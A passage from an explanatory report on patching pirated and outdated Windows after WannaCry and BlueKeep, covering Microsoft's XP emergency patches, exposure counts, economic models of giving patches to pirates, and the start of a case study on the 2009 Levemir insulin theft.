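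Several news reports blamed piracy for WannaCry's spread and said that pirated copies could not receive the patch. Engadget's *Pirated Windows led to WannaCry's spread in China and Russia* (2017) stated this as fact. McDonald (2017), in *China's fondness for pirated software raises risks in attack*, quoted Zhao Boyu, a network engineer in Beijing, who said that pirated versions "couldn't use that service". Both statements contradict the policy that Microsoft had repeated since 2005. Softpedia's *Users running pirated Windows most affected by WannaCry* made the same claim but then conceded that users could install updates on pirated copies, though the difficulty depended on the release.

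The simplest explanation is that the patch was available but many users had switched off updates, as they had in 2008. To the user, such a copy looks much the same as one that cannot be patched. Alternatively, whoever pirated a copy may have altered it so that patches failed, as Cherry had suspected in 2005. Zhao said that Chinese sellers often add "back doors" to pirated software to get into buyers' computers, so some copies had been changed. But pirated copies of Windows 7 apparently accepted the BlueKeep fix two years later, which suggests that piracy alone did not prevent patching.

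Some computers also lacked the patch because their version of Windows was too old. Microsoft had stopped supporting Windows XP and made a patch for it generally available only after the attack began. Until then, even a licensed XP machine was exposed unless its owner paid for custom support.

Other explanations have little to do with piracy. In Caixin Global's *‘WannaCry’ Ransomware Hijacks China’s Schools, Government Agencies*, Tan Jianfeng, president of a Shanghai security trade association, blamed poor maintenance of public and company computers. Network settings also mattered. WannaCry entered through port 445, which Windows uses for file sharing. Most Chinese internet providers blocked the port, but many universities and public bodies did not. An open port explains how the worm could reach so many machines, but not why they lacked the March patch, which would have protected them even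 with the port open.

Zhao also said that most of the Chinese victims were unlicensed users. That may be true, but it is weak evidence about the cause, because the BSA estimated that about 70% of computers in China ran unlicensed software. Most victims would have been unlicensed even if WannaCry had struck at random. The New York Times was more careful, noting in *China, Addicted to Bootleg Software* (2017) that it was unclear whether every affected institution used pirated software.

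The claim that pirated copies could not receive the patch is probably not true generally for supported versions of Windows. Disabled updates and poor maintenance more likely left most of those machines exposed, though nobody in these reports had examined the infected computers.

### The repair tool from Qihoo 360

Many of these machines had another source of help in Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company that supported pirated and outdated versions of Windows. An employee of China Telecom, a state-run telecommunications company, told Mozur of The New York Times that a patch from the employer had not worked and that staff were told to use one from Qihoo 360 instead. The employee did not say why the first patch failed or whether the computers had pirated copies.

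On Sunday 14 May, Qihoo 360 published *周一开机保障指南及工具包* (2017), a guide and set of tools for switching on computers safely on Monday. WannaCry had struck on Friday evening in China, and the company expected a second wave when people returned to work. It advised them to disconnect their PCs from the network before switching them on and to get the main tool from an administrator, who could copy it from a write-protected USB stick. The tool worked offline and, with one click, checked for the flaw, repaired it and shut down the vulnerable file-sharing service. After a restart and a second check, the PC could go back online.

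The tool probably installed Microsoft's own patches, since the guide said administrators could instead choose the right patch for their version of Windows by hand. Qihoo 360 gave users a way to get these patches without turning on automatic updates, contacting Microsoft or passing a licence check. The guide did not mention licences. Someone who feared that Microsoft would detect a pirated copy could get the patches from a company with no stake in whether they had paid for Windows.

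This approach required users to let another company make deep changes to their computers, and criminals could exploit that willingness by offering fake repair tools. Qihoo 360 could also reach machines quickly because many Chinese users and institutions already knew its products, an advantage a new intermediary would not have in an emergency. There is no public count of the pirated copies it repaired. It continued in this role when Microsoft ended support for Windows 7 in January 2020, offering a "shield" for PCs that still ran it, according to Huanqiu's *360安全大脑上线Win 7盾甲 拦截2020年首个0day漏洞*.

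## The Windows XP patch released during WannaCry

On 12 May 2017, the day WannaCry struck, Microsoft published a patch for everyone still running Windows XP, including people with pirated copies. But it turned out that the worm could hardly infect XP, so the patch did little against WannaCry, and its value depends mostly on how much it helped against later attacks.

### From end of support to emergency patch

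Microsoft ended support for Windows XP in April 2014. After that, it normally provided new XP patches only through custom support, a paid programme that Computerworld described as limited to corporate customers. It made an early exception in May 2014, when it gave all XP users a fix for a flaw in Internet Explorer.

On 14 March 2017 Microsoft patched a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. Supported versions, such as Windows 7 and Windows 10, got the patch through the normal update service. In April a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that Dark Reading's *WannaCry Hit Windows 7 Machines Most* attributed to the US National Security Agency (NSA). One of them, EternalBlue, exploited the flaw Microsoft had just patched. Another, DoublePulsar, was a back door that let an attacker run other programs on the machine. From then on, anyone with modest skills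 could attack a PC that lacked the patch.

WannaCry, a ransomware worm that encrypted victims' files and demanded payment to unlock them, appeared on Friday 12 May. English hospitals began reporting trouble late that morning, and a security researcher halted the worm that evening. Late the same day, Microsoft released the patch for Windows XP, Windows 8 and Windows Server 2003. In Microsoft's *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks*, Phillip Misner, a security manager at the company, called this a "highly unusual step" and said Microsoft took it because of the potential impact on customers and their businesses.

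### How the worm spread and how one web address stopped it

An infected PC searched for other machines that accepted file-sharing connections and tried EternalBlue on each one. The attack corrupts part of the target's memory and does not always work, so WannaCry made up to five attempts per address. If an attempt succeeded, the worm installed DoublePulsar and used it to deliver a copy of itself, without the user having to click on anything. The new copy encrypted the files on that machine and started its own search.

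WannaCry also contained what became known as a kill switch. Each time the program started on a newly infected machine, it tried to contact a web address that nobody had registered. If it got an answer, it stopped before encrypting anything. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* suggested that the worm's creators meant this to detect sandboxes, isolated systems in which analysts study malware. Some sandboxes answer every request, so a reply from an unregistered address would indicate that the program was running in one. A Kryptos Logic researcher known as MalwareTech registered the address to track the worm. The address then answered every copy of WannaCry that could reach it, and those copies shut down.

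Kryptos Logic estimated that WannaCry had disrupted a few hundred thousand systems before the kill switch was activated and reached another 2 to 3 million afterwards without harming them. These figures are rough because many computers can share one internet address. The company counted about 727,000 addresses over two weeks and had to make assumptions about how often each machine restarted. It also had an interest in a high estimate, since one of its employees had stopped the worm.

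The kill switch probably protected far more machines from WannaCry than the XP patch did. It worked for both licensed and pirated copies, and owners didn't have to do anything, because the worm itself contacted the kill switch's address. But it left the flaw unpatched. Kryptos Logic described one organisation whose first infection came on 18 May and whose network had contacted the address almost 150,000 times by 25 May. Because no files were locked, its staff may not have noticed. The protection also depended on keeping one address online while attackers flooded it with traffic, and it failed wherever an internet provider or firewall blocked the address as malicious.

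### A patch that users had to fetch

Microsoft used pull delivery for the XP patch. Misner's post linked to separate downloads for different versions of Windows, and users had to choose, download and install the right one themselves.

Some users struggled to find or install the right patch. Krebs on Security (2017), a news site, reported the release the same day, and readers described their difficulties in the comments. One installed what looked like the correct XP patch but got a message that the computer had a different version of Windows. Another said there were two XP patches, one for the "embedded" edition built into equipment. A third could not get a working patch for a non-English copy until Microsoft corrected its links, and a fourth complained that XP's own browser could no longer open the relevant pages. These complaints do not show how common the problems were, because people who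 had no trouble were less likely to comment. But readers of a specialist security site are probably better than most people at installing patches.

People with pirated copies faced the same obstacles as everyone else, but the patch did not check their licence. In an advisory the following month, Microsoft (2017) listed the WannaCry patch among the updates for older versions of Windows and noted that the update "does not check for Windows Genuine Advantage status". This was consistent with Microsoft's long-standing policy on non-genuine copies. Someone afraid that automatic updates would expose a pirated copy could download this one file and leave automatic updates off.

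### Which machines WannaCry infected

Early reports attributed much of the damage to Windows XP. Krebs on Security wrote on the first day that many of the hardest-hit organisations were still using unsupported versions of Windows, and that this was why Microsoft had made an exception and released the patch.

Figures from Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company, soon contradicted this. Costin Raiu, who led its research team, told Computerworld that 98.4% of the WannaCry attacks Kaspersky's software detected were on Windows 7. He knew of fewer than a dozen cases on XP, and most of those seemed to come from testers who had infected their own machines. About 8% of Windows PCs ran XP at the time, so XP would have made up about 8% of the cases if the worm had infected all versions equally.

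Kaspersky based these figures on attacks that its software detected and blocked, though some news reports presented them as shares of infections. The figures cover only machines with Kaspersky's software, and those machines may differ from others. They could also miss XP machines that crashed before the ransomware arrived, because the software would have had nothing to detect.

Kryptos Logic's laboratory tests suggest that this often happened. Its researchers ran WannaCry on a Windows server and watched it attack other unpatched machines on the same network. A Windows 7 machine became infected after several attempts. XP machines with Service Pack 2 and Service Pack 3 did not, though the one with Service Pack 3 sometimes crashed. The researchers then installed the DoublePulsar back door themselves so the worm could skip the step that had failed. Windows 7 again became infected, while both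 XP machines kept crashing and restarting. WannaCry could encrypt an XP machine's files only if someone ran the program on it directly.

The tests covered only a few configurations, and the researchers could not infect one server version that others had reported attacking successfully. But Raiu had independently concluded that WannaCry's developers had not built in support for XP, and Kaspersky's detections fit that explanation.

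The XP patch could therefore have prevented only a little of WannaCry's damage. Microsoft also released it late, at about the time the kill switch took effect. It may have prevented some crashes. Kryptos Logic thought such crashes were probably numerous, and a crash is serious if the machine controls a hospital scanner.

Raiu thought Microsoft was worried about what might come next, because somebody could adapt EternalBlue to work reliably against XP. That was a reasonable fear. SecurityWeek's *Windows 7 Most Hit by WannaCry Ransomware* reported that a cryptocurrency miner and another piece of malware had been using the same exploit for weeks, and that a second ransomware family, UIWIX, also used it. Dark Reading described EternalRocks, a worm that combined six of the leaked NSA tools. In June the destructive NotPetya attack also used EternalBlue. It is unclear how many XP users had installed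 the patch, or how many XP machines these attacks would have infected without it.

Most of WannaCry's victims were using Windows 7, for which Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, so they did not need an emergency patch.

### The health service in England

England's National Health Service (NHS) is an example of an organisation that missed a patch that had been available for two months. WannaCry affected at least 80 of the 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). It infected and locked computers at 34 of them. The other 46 reported disruption without infection, in many cases because staff had shut down systems as a precaution. The worm also infected 595 general practices. Officials estimated that the NHS cancelled more than 19,000 appointments, and five trusts had to divert emergency patients.

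Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7 without the March patch. XP accounted for only a minority of the problems, though many people assumed that the NHS had suffered because it relied on XP. The National Audit Office found that only about 5% of NHS computers and equipment ran XP, while more than 90% of devices ran Windows 7. Krebs on Security repeated British press reports that about 90% of NHS care facilities still used XP. Both XP figures could be right if most facilities had at least a few XP machines.

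These organisations were easy to reach because NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, knew which ones to contact. It emailed them on 17 March and 28 April, asking them to apply the patch. But it had no power to make them do so, and the Department of Health had no formal way of checking whether they had. NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

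Patching went faster once users didn't have to do it themselves. Over the weekend after the attack, NHS England worked with the companies that ran general practices' IT systems to patch those systems. By Sunday evening, 3,486 practices (44%) had the necessary patches, although some may have installed them earlier.

Some of the remaining XP machines were inside medical equipment such as MRI scanners. Hospitals could not update these themselves, so even with a free patch on Microsoft's website, they depended on the manufacturers to install it. The manufacturers' support was often poor. A hospital could still protect a scanner by disconnecting it from the network, though staff might then have to move images and records by hand.

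### More patches in June 2017

On 13 June 2017, a month after WannaCry, Microsoft released a larger group of patches for XP and other unsupported versions of Windows, this time without waiting for an outbreak. According to BornCity's *Security update KB4024323 for Windows XP/ Server 2003*, Adrienne Hall, Microsoft's general manager for crisis management, said some flaws carried an elevated risk of attack by governments or copycats. TechTarget reported that two of the XP patches blocked other leaked NSA tools, one of which attacked Remote Desktop, the feature that lets people control a PC from elsewhere.

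Microsoft's advisory also listed much older patches, including the 2008 fix for the flaw that Conficker had used. XP users again had to download the patches manually, but the downloads did not require a licence check.

### Should Microsoft have released the patch sooner, or at all?

The speed of the May release suggests that Microsoft already had an XP patch for its custom support customers. Misner wrote that the company was making the update for systems "in custom support only" broadly available, which implies that some customers could already get it. In its *June 2017 security update release* (2017), Microsoft said more explicitly that some of the next group of patches were existing ones for older platforms under custom support agreements. Microsoft can therefore be accused of withholding a finished patch from people who would not or could not pay, even after the tools to attack them had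 become public.

In Microsoft's defence, the paying customers helped to fund the patch. If the company gave every XP patch to everyone, few organisations would buy custom support, and Microsoft might stop writing patches for XP. XP users also had years to move to a newer version of Windows. The UK government wrote to NHS trusts in 2014 to say that they needed robust plans for leaving XP, and offered help with security only until April 2015.

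This defence works for ordinary flaws but is much weaker for EternalBlue after the April leak, because unpatched machines then put paying customers at risk too. Publishing the finished patch would have cost Microsoft little except some custom support sales, and XP users would have had about four weeks to install it. The delay turned out to matter little because WannaCry worked badly on XP, but Microsoft could not have counted on that.

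Others may think that Microsoft should not have released the patch for free. People have less reason to leave an old system if they expect the vendor to patch it in an emergency, a problem economists call moral hazard. A free patch is also unfair to organisations that paid to upgrade or bought custom support. Microsoft seems to have been aware of the moral hazard. Eric Doerr, who ran its Security Response Center, said in June that the new patches "should not be viewed as a departure from our standard servicing policies", according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Nation State Attacks* (2017).

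Such a statement becomes less convincing each time Microsoft makes another exception, as it did in 2019. But the exceptions provided only a small part of the patches an outdated system needs. In *Long Live Windows 10... With 0patch*, Kolsek (2024) counted more than 70 publicly known critical flaws in Windows 7 that had emerged since its free updates ended in January 2020. Kolsek's company sells unofficial patches and benefits from alarming figures, but relying on an occasional free patch from Microsoft would be foolish even if the count were much lower.

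Moral hazard also requires that people have a choice. A hospital with XP inside a scanner may be unable to upgrade without replacing the scanner, so withholding a patch harms the hospital without changing what it does. The argument applies better to an office that keeps XP to save money. It is unknown how many such offices put off an upgrade because of the free patches, but the possibility of an emergency patch, on unknown terms and perhaps after an attack has begun, seems a weak reason to wait.

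### BlueKeep and the machines that stayed exposed

On 14 May 2019 Microsoft again released patches for XP and Windows Server 2003, this time to fix a flaw in Remote Desktop Services that became known as BlueKeep. An attacker could exploit the flaw without a password or any action by the user. Microsoft's *Prevent a worm by updating Remote Desktop Services (CVE-2019-0708)* (2019) warned that a worm could use it to spread as WannaCry had, although the company had not yet seen anyone exploit it. The flaw also affected Windows 7 and two versions of Windows Server that Microsoft still supported, which could receive the patch automatically.

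Unlike the file-sharing patch of 2017, the BlueKeep patch left public evidence of how many machines went without it. Anyone can remotely test many of the machines that accept Remote Desktop connections from the internet to see whether they still have the flaw. Two weeks after the release, Errata Security's *Almost One Million Vulnerable to BlueKeep Vuln (CVE-2019-0708)* (2019) described such a test. A scan of the whole internet found over 7 million machines that responded on the port, or numbered channel, that Remote Desktop uses. Only about half were really running Remote Desktop. A slower program then tried to check each machine that had responded for the flaw and confirmed that 923,671 were vulnerable. Further scans brought the total to about 950,000. The program could not test another 1.2 million machines because they required a login first, which would also have stopped a worm from getting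 in that way.

Microsoft's *A reminder to update your systems to prevent a worm* (2019) cited reports of nearly one million exposed computers and urged their owners to update them. The security company Bitsight tracked the number over the following weeks.

| Date | Machines still exposed to BlueKeep | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2019 | about 950,000 | Errata Security |
| 31 May 2019 | 972,829 | Bitsight |
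| 2 July 2019 | 805,665 | Bitsight |
| 23 July 2019 | 788,214 | Bitsight |
| November 2020 | 246,869 | Kopriva |

The number of exposed machines fell by 17% in June, according to Bitsight's *Industry Response to the BlueKeep Vulnerability* (2019). Only 92,082 of the 167,164 machines that left the count were still online with the patch installed. The others may have gone offline, changed address or stopped accepting Remote Desktop connections. China had the most exposed machines and accounted for about two-thirds of the fall, so widespread piracy there evidently did not prevent a response.

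The number of exposed machines then fell much more slowly. *State of BlueKeep Exposure & Insight Into Affected Systems* (Dahlberg, 2019) found that the average daily decrease had gone from more than 5,000 machines to about 831. Ten weeks after the release, 81% of the machines Bitsight had counted at the end of May were still exposed.

Even reports of real attacks seem to have made little difference. In early November 2019, attackers used BlueKeep in a widely reported campaign that did not involve a worm. In *Did the recent malicious BlueKeep campaign have any positive impact*, Kopriva (2019) used data from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to track what share of the machines responding on the Remote Desktop port were vulnerable. That share kept falling at roughly the same pace as before, though he was writing only about a week after the news broke.

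A year later, Kopriva (2020), in *Heartbleed, BlueKeep and other vulnerabilities that didn't disappear*, used Shodan and found 246,869 machines still exposed. That is about a quarter of Bitsight's first count, but the two are only roughly comparable because Shodan's results are not always current. Some of the machines no longer counted had probably been retired rather than patched.

These counts come closest to measuring how widely a pull patch gets installed, but they mix push and pull delivery. Bitsight identified the Windows version on just over half of the machines still exposed on 23 July. SecurityWeek's *BlueKeep Patching Efforts Sink* gave approximate numbers for each version, including 10,000 machines running XP and 60,000 running the two releases of Server 2003. These unsupported versions made up only about 15% of the machines Bitsight could identify. Most of the rest ran versions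 that could receive the patch automatically.

Most machines with automatic updates on would have installed the patch before the first scan, two weeks after the release. The supported machines that the scans picked up were therefore mostly those whose owners had turned updates off or delayed them, so the scans do not show that automatic delivery failed. Those owners, too, had to choose to install the patch. The scans also could not reach PCs behind home routers or company firewalls, or determine whether a copy of Windows was licensed.

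The figures still suggest that many machines remain unprotected for months after a patch is published, even with repeated warnings. By November 2019, the BlueKeep worm that most security experts expected had not appeared. If it had, hundreds of thousands of machines would have been vulnerable.

### Windows 10 and the next exception

Microsoft does not appear to have made a similar exception for an unsupported version of Windows since BlueKeep. The most obvious candidate for another exception is Windows 10, whose routine free updates ended in October 2025. Canalys, a market research firm cited by Kolsek, had estimated that 240 million computers could not meet the hardware requirements of Windows 11.

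In November 2025 Microsoft did issue an update for Windows 10 PCs not enrolled in Extended Security Updates (ESU), but it was meant to fix a fault that had stopped people from enrolling (Maruccia, *Microsoft releases critical update to fix Windows 10 enrollment issues*).

In July 2026 Microsoft fixed 570 security flaws across its products, including two that attackers were already exploiting. Windows Latest's *Windows 10 KB5099539 out with RDP security upgrade* (2026) reported that anyone could download that month's Windows 10 update from Microsoft's website, but could install it only on a PC with Extended Security Updates (ESU) active. In 2017, by contrast, an XP user who found the WannaCry patch could install it without paying or enrolling.

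Microsoft might still help if a worm began spreading through Windows 10. Attackers regularly exploit new flaws, but Microsoft made its exceptions in 2017 and 2019 in response to a worm outbreak, leaked NSA tools and a flaw that could have led to another WannaCry. It may not have faced a comparable emergency since free updates for Windows 10 ended.

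## Economic models of giving patches to pirates

Lazar put no numbers on the trade-off behind Microsoft's policy, but several economists have modelled it. Pirates who patch endanger other users less, but access to patches also makes a pirated copy a better substitute for a paid one. The economists agree that both effects are real but disagree about when withholding patches is better for society.

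### How unpatched machines endanger each other

August, Dao and Kim (2018), in *Market Segmentation and Software Security*, gave a simple formula for the danger. For a user who does not patch:

expected loss = q × u × a × v

Here q is the probability that an attack appears, u is the share of the population with unpatched copies, a is how damaging an attack is, and v is how much this user values the software. The user patches if the expected loss exceeds the cost of patching. People who value the software most have the most to lose, so they are the most likely to patch.

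Each person who skips a patch raises u slightly, which raises the expected loss of every other unpatched user. This is an externality because a self-interested user ignores the harm to others. In this formula a patched machine is completely safe, so only other unpatched users are harmed. That understates the harm, because criminals also use infected machines to send spam and flood websites, as August and colleagues noted. Their full model also includes attacks whose likelihood does not depend on u, such as those aimed at a particular firm, and patching pirates does not protect other users from these.

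Skipping a patch can be a sensible choice for an individual firm or home user. Firms have to test patches before installing them, at a cost of around $1,000 per server according to studies that August and colleagues cite. Home users mostly face inconvenience and the risk that an update will crash the machine.

### An illustration with 100 machines

Suppose a network has 60 licensed machines and 40 pirated ones, and 48 of the licensed machines are patched. The expected loss for each unpatched machine is $100 times the share of all machines that are unpatched. The vendor can restrict patches to licensed users or offer them to everyone. If it offers them to everyone, half the pirates install them. These numbers are invented, and the example ignores the cost of patching.

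| | Licensed users only | Everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Unpatched machines | 52 | 32 |
| Expected loss per unpatched machine | $52 | $32 |
| Total loss of licensed users | $624 | $384 |
| Total loss of pirates | $2,080 | $640 |
| Average loss per licensed user | $10.40 | $6.40 |
| Average loss per pirate | $52 | $16 |

Letting pirates install the patches saves the licensed users $240 in total, although none of them changes their behavior. The 12 licensed users who do not patch are safer because 20 pirates have patched their copies.

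The last two rows show the vendor's problem. When only licensed users can patch, the average licensed user loses $41.60 less than the average pirate, which is a good reason to pay for a licence. When everyone can patch, the difference is only $9.60, so the vendor may have to cut its price or accept that some customers will pirate instead.

Restricting patches would keep the network as safe as letting pirates patch only if it persuaded enough pirates to buy a licence. If new customers patch at the same 80% rate as existing ones, at least 25 of the 40 pirates would have to buy one to bring the number of unpatched machines down to 32.

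### August and Tunca's model

In *Let the Pirates Patch?*, August and Tunca (2008) modeled this kind of security risk in a market where people can pirate software. Each person buys the software, pirates it or does without. Anyone with access to the patch then decides whether to install it, and the risk to unpatched users grows with the number of unpatched machines. The vendor chooses whether to give patches to everyone or only to licensed users. The best choice depends on how inclined people are to pirate and how strictly the authorities enforce copyright.

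August and Tunca found that withholding patches from pirates is more profitable when many people are inclined to pirate, or when the security risk is high and enforcement is weak. Losing patches is a stronger deterrent when attacks are likely and pirates face few other penalties. If few people are inclined to pirate, however, withholding patches is more profitable only when enforcement is strong. A plausible explanation is that under weak enforcement the few determined pirates continue without patches and endanger paying customers, while strong enforcement makes piracy unattractive enough that losing patches leads pirates to stop.

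When patching costs are low enough, the vendor earns most by giving patches to everyone. Costs may be that low for home users of Windows, who only have to leave automatic updates on. If so, Microsoft's policy could be good for business as well as public safety. Costs are less likely to be that low for firms that test every patch.

The most profitable policy is not always best for society. August and Tunca found that giving pirates patches can maximise social welfare when enforcement is weak, but that withholding them can be better when enforcement is strong. They expected the second result to surprise people, since withholding patches leaves pirates' machines exposed. The explanation may be that strong enforcement leaves few pirates, and the threat of losing patches turns some of those into customers.

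Restricting patches to paying customers also gives the vendor less reason to prevent flaws, because flaws make a licence more valuable. August and Tunca found that a vendor can use restriction as a substitute for investing in security, which significantly reduces welfare. This is a strong argument against letting vendors alone decide who gets patches.

Tougher enforcement against piracy lowers a vendor's profit in certain cases. But governments can sometimes use enforcement to protect intellectual property and raise social welfare at the same time.

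*Network Software Security and User Incentives*, an earlier paper whose model has no pirates, compared ways to get users to patch. It found that when the security risk and patching costs are both high, paying users a rebate for patching is better for both the vendor and society than making patching compulsory. A vendor could hardly pay rebates to pirates, so free access to the patch is probably the most it can offer them.

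### Attackers who choose how hard to try

Attackers may respond to the vendor's policy, because exploiting a flaw is more worthwhile when many machines cannot get the patch. Rahman, Kannan and Tawarmalani modeled an attacker who weighs this in *The Countervailing Incentive of Restricted Patch Distribution* (2006), and published a later version, *Economic and Policy Implications of Restricted Patch Distribution*, in 2016.

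In the 2006 model, the government first sets the level of enforcement. The vendor then chooses a price, the quality of the patch and whether pirates can have it. Finally, the attacker decides how much effort to make while users decide whether to buy or pirate. Nobody goes without the software, and everyone who can get the patch installs it. A user's net benefit is:

buying: (1 − β(1 − x)) × θ² − p

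pirating: (1 − β(1 − xz)) × θ² × (1 − α)

The software sells at price p and is worth θ² to a user of type θ, where θ runs from 0 to 1. The probability β that the attacker finds a way into an unprotected machine rises with the attacker's effort. The patch stops a share x of attacks, and z is 1 if pirates can have the patch and 0 if they cannot. Enforcement removes a share α of a pirated copy's value.

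The first formula minus the second, leaving out the price, gives the advantage of a licensed copy over a pirated one. If attacks and patch quality stay the same, restricting the patch increases this advantage by (1 − α)βx for each unit of θ². The increase is large when the patch is good and attacks are common. It is zero if nobody attacks, the patch does not work, or enforcement has already made pirated copies worthless.

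Attacks make the software less valuable to everyone, which Rahman and colleagues called the "adverse effect". But when only customers have the patch, attacks hurt pirates more than customers, which lets the vendor charge more for protection. This "countervailing effect" outweighs the adverse effect when a good patch is cheap to make and enforcement is weak. When enforcement is strong enough, the vendor does better by giving everyone the patch.

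### How restriction can leave more pirates

*Economic and Policy Implications of Restricted Patch Distribution* found that withholding patches from pirates increases piracy in some cases, because the vendor may raise its price so much that more people pirate than if the patch were free to all. People usually justify withholding patches by arguing that it discourages piracy.

The reason is a feedback loop. A higher price makes some customers pirate the software instead. They no longer have the patch, so attacks become more rewarding and the attacker tries harder. Protection is then worth more to the remaining customers, so the vendor can charge them more. The vendor sells fewer copies but can still make more money.

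The 2006 formulas already imply this result. If the vendor gives everyone the patch, one-third of users buy and two-thirds pirate at its best price, always. If it restricts the patch and attacks continue, more than two-thirds pirate whenever x, the share of attacks the patch stops, is greater than α, the share of a pirated copy's value that enforcement removes.

The table shows solutions of the 2006 model at three levels of enforcement. It uses illustrative costs of 0.1 for the attacker's effort and 0.01 for the vendor's work on the patch. Welfare is the combined benefit to customers, pirates and the vendor, and excludes the attacker's gains and the cost of enforcement.

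| Enforcement (α) | Who gets the patch | Price | Pirates | Attacks the patch stops | Vendor's profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Everyone | 0.02 | 67% | 33% | 0.004 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | Customers only | 0.31 | 72% | 85% | 0.068 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | Everyone | 0.22 | 67% | 80% | 0.058 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | Customers only | 0.35 | 69% | 87% | 0.088 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | Everyone | 0.40 | 67% | 80% | 0.117 | 0.23 |
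| 0.9 | Customers only | 0.40 | 67% | 89% | 0.110 | 0.20 |

When enforcement is weak, restricting the patch to buyers leads to more piracy but is better for society. If everyone gets the patch, a licensed copy is hardly better than a pirated one, so the vendor can charge almost nothing and makes a poor patch. Restricting it gives the vendor a reason to make a good patch, though that patch protects only the 28% who buy.

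Welfare is highest when enforcement is moderate and everyone gets patches, but the vendor would earn more by restricting patches. Rahman and colleagues therefore recommended that governments able to enforce copyright moderately also require vendors to release patches to all users. Under very strong enforcement, the vendor would release patches to everyone even without a requirement, but welfare is lower because enforcement destroys much of the benefit that pirates get from the software.

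### Why the models disagree

The two models have nearly opposite implications for which patch policy is best for welfare. August and Tunca found that letting pirates have patches can be best when anti-piracy enforcement is weak, and that withholding them can be best when it is strong. Rahman and colleagues favoured withholding patches when enforcement is weak and providing them when the government can afford more enforcement.

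The published version of the second model emphasises that earlier work treated the attacker's effort as independent of the vendor's policy. That difference explains the result about more pirates. Holding β fixed in the 2006 formulas removes the feedback loop, so two-thirds of users pirate under either policy.

It does not explain why restriction is better under weak enforcement, because that result holds even with β fixed. The result depends on who is willing to pay. Rahman and colleagues assumed that people choose purely by comparing the legal and pirated copies. With no enforcement and open patches, the copies are identical, so nobody buys and the vendor has no income to spend on patches. August and Tunca let the population's tendency to pirate vary, which allows for people who pay even when piracy is easy. They also made patching costly, so access to a patch doesn't guarantee a safe machine.

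On this point, August and Tunca's assumption seems to fit the Windows market better. Microsoft has kept selling Windows while patching pirated copies, so open patches evidently do not make a licence worthless. People also pay for support, for other updates and to stay within the law. The 2006 model's argument for restricting patches is more relevant to products whose licensed copies have no other advantage over pirated ones.

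None of this shows how large the effects are in practice. Rahman and colleagues assumed specific mathematical functions and a vendor without competitors, and they left testing the model against real data to future research.

### Network effects and discounts for automatic updates

Many programs become more useful as more people use them, because users can exchange files and help each other. In Lahiri's (2012) model, stronger network effects of this kind call for the least tolerant policy, in which pirates get neither security fixes nor new functions. Vendors have sometimes tolerated piracy because pirates enlarge the network and make the paid version more attractive, but Lahiri found that this reasoning fails for patches. One possible reason is that a large network also makes a pirated copy more valuable, so the vendor needs another way to set the paid copy apart.

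August, Dao and Kim asked how a vendor could get more of its own customers to patch. They proposed charging people for the right to decide whether to install patches, and giving a discount to those who accept automatic updates. People who would otherwise neglect patches then have to pay to keep that option. They found that this can greatly reduce the number of unpatched machines and increase the vendor's profit, although it may lower social welfare when automatic updates are little burden to users.

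A discount offers no benefit to pirates, who haven't paid for the software, but a vendor could still give patches only to those who accept automatic installation. According to Yam, Microsoft did roughly this when it limited non-genuine copies of Windows XP to Automatic Updates.

### Distrust, deception and hostile holders

The models assume that pirates understand the vendor's offer and believe it. In reality, some switch off updates because they fear what else the vendor will install, as Chinese users did in 2008. A model could represent this fear as an extra cost of patching that only pirates bear, but Rahman and colleagues ruled out such costs. Distrust reduces both the benefit of an open policy and the commercial objection to it. In the example of 100 machines, if only 4 of the 40 pirates trusted the patch, licensed users would lose $576 instead of $384, and opening the patches would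 save them only $48. It would also cost the vendor less, because the average pirate would still lose $43.20 and have a strong reason to buy.

Unwitting holders fit the models even less well, because they believe they have already paid and so are not choosing between a free copy and a paid one. If half of the 40 pirates in the example were unwitting and remained unaware, restricting patches could persuade at most 20 to buy, fewer than the 25 needed to make the network as safe as open patches would.

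The economic models also assume that pirates and attackers are different people. A pirate's machine endangers others only when someone else breaks into it, so a patch that protects the pirate also protects other users. This is a reasonable simplification for Windows, because an attacker gains little from having a patched copy. It could fail for a stolen AI model, whose holder may intend to use the model itself to cause harm. A fix that made the model more reliable could then make the holder more dangerous, and the externality that justifies giving patches to pirates would become a reason to withhold the fix.

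## How an alert about stolen medicine works: the Levemir insulin theft of 2009

Nobody can patch a stolen medicine, so a manufacturer or regulator has to persuade people to stop using it. The theft of Levemir, a long-acting insulin made by the Danish company Novo Nordisk, is a useful example because investigators traced some of the vials from a truck in North Carolina to pharmacies and patients.

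### From the truck to the pharmacy

On 5 February 2009, thieves in Conover, North Carolina, stole a truckload of Novo Nordisk medicines worth $10.9 million. The load included three lots of Levemir, 129,000 vials in all by the FDA's count.

Eban (2011) traced what happened next in *Drug theft goes big*, an article for Fortune magazine. On 10 February at least 33,000 of the vials reached Ocean Pharmed, a licensed wholesaler in South Carolina. An employee told investigators that the company had called him in after midnight to help unload them. Ocean Pharmed quickly resold the insulin to Altec Medical, another wholesaler in the state, for about half the usual wholesale price. Altec sold at least 9,500 vials to HealthSource Distributors in Baltimore, which supplied Kroger, one of the largest grocery and pharmacy chains in the United States.

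The vials came with a pedigree, a document meant to list every earlier sale of a drug. It falsely named the large distributor AmerisourceBergen as the original seller, and the company said nobody had checked with it. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Case Studies* (2014) reports that the pedigree dated this supposed sale to 7 February, the day after the theft was reported. A buyer who knew about the theft could have spotted the problem from the lot numbers and the date alone.

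Much of this account comes from an FDA agent's affidavit supporting a search warrant, so it describes investigators' beliefs, not a court's findings. Lawyers for Ocean Pharmed and Altec declined to comment to Eban. HealthSource's lawyer said the company obeyed the law and met its obligation to protect the medicines it sold.

### Four months before the public heard

Novo Nordisk told the police and the FDA about the theft immediately. On 17 February it wrote to all its authorised distributors and to retail pharmacies, listing the three lots and warning them not to sell the insulin. Ocean Pharmed had received its vials a week earlier. Novo Nordisk sent the letter to Kroger too, but Kroger still bought some of the stolen vials. Kroger would not discuss the letter with Eban, so it is unclear whether the people who chose its suppliers had seen it.

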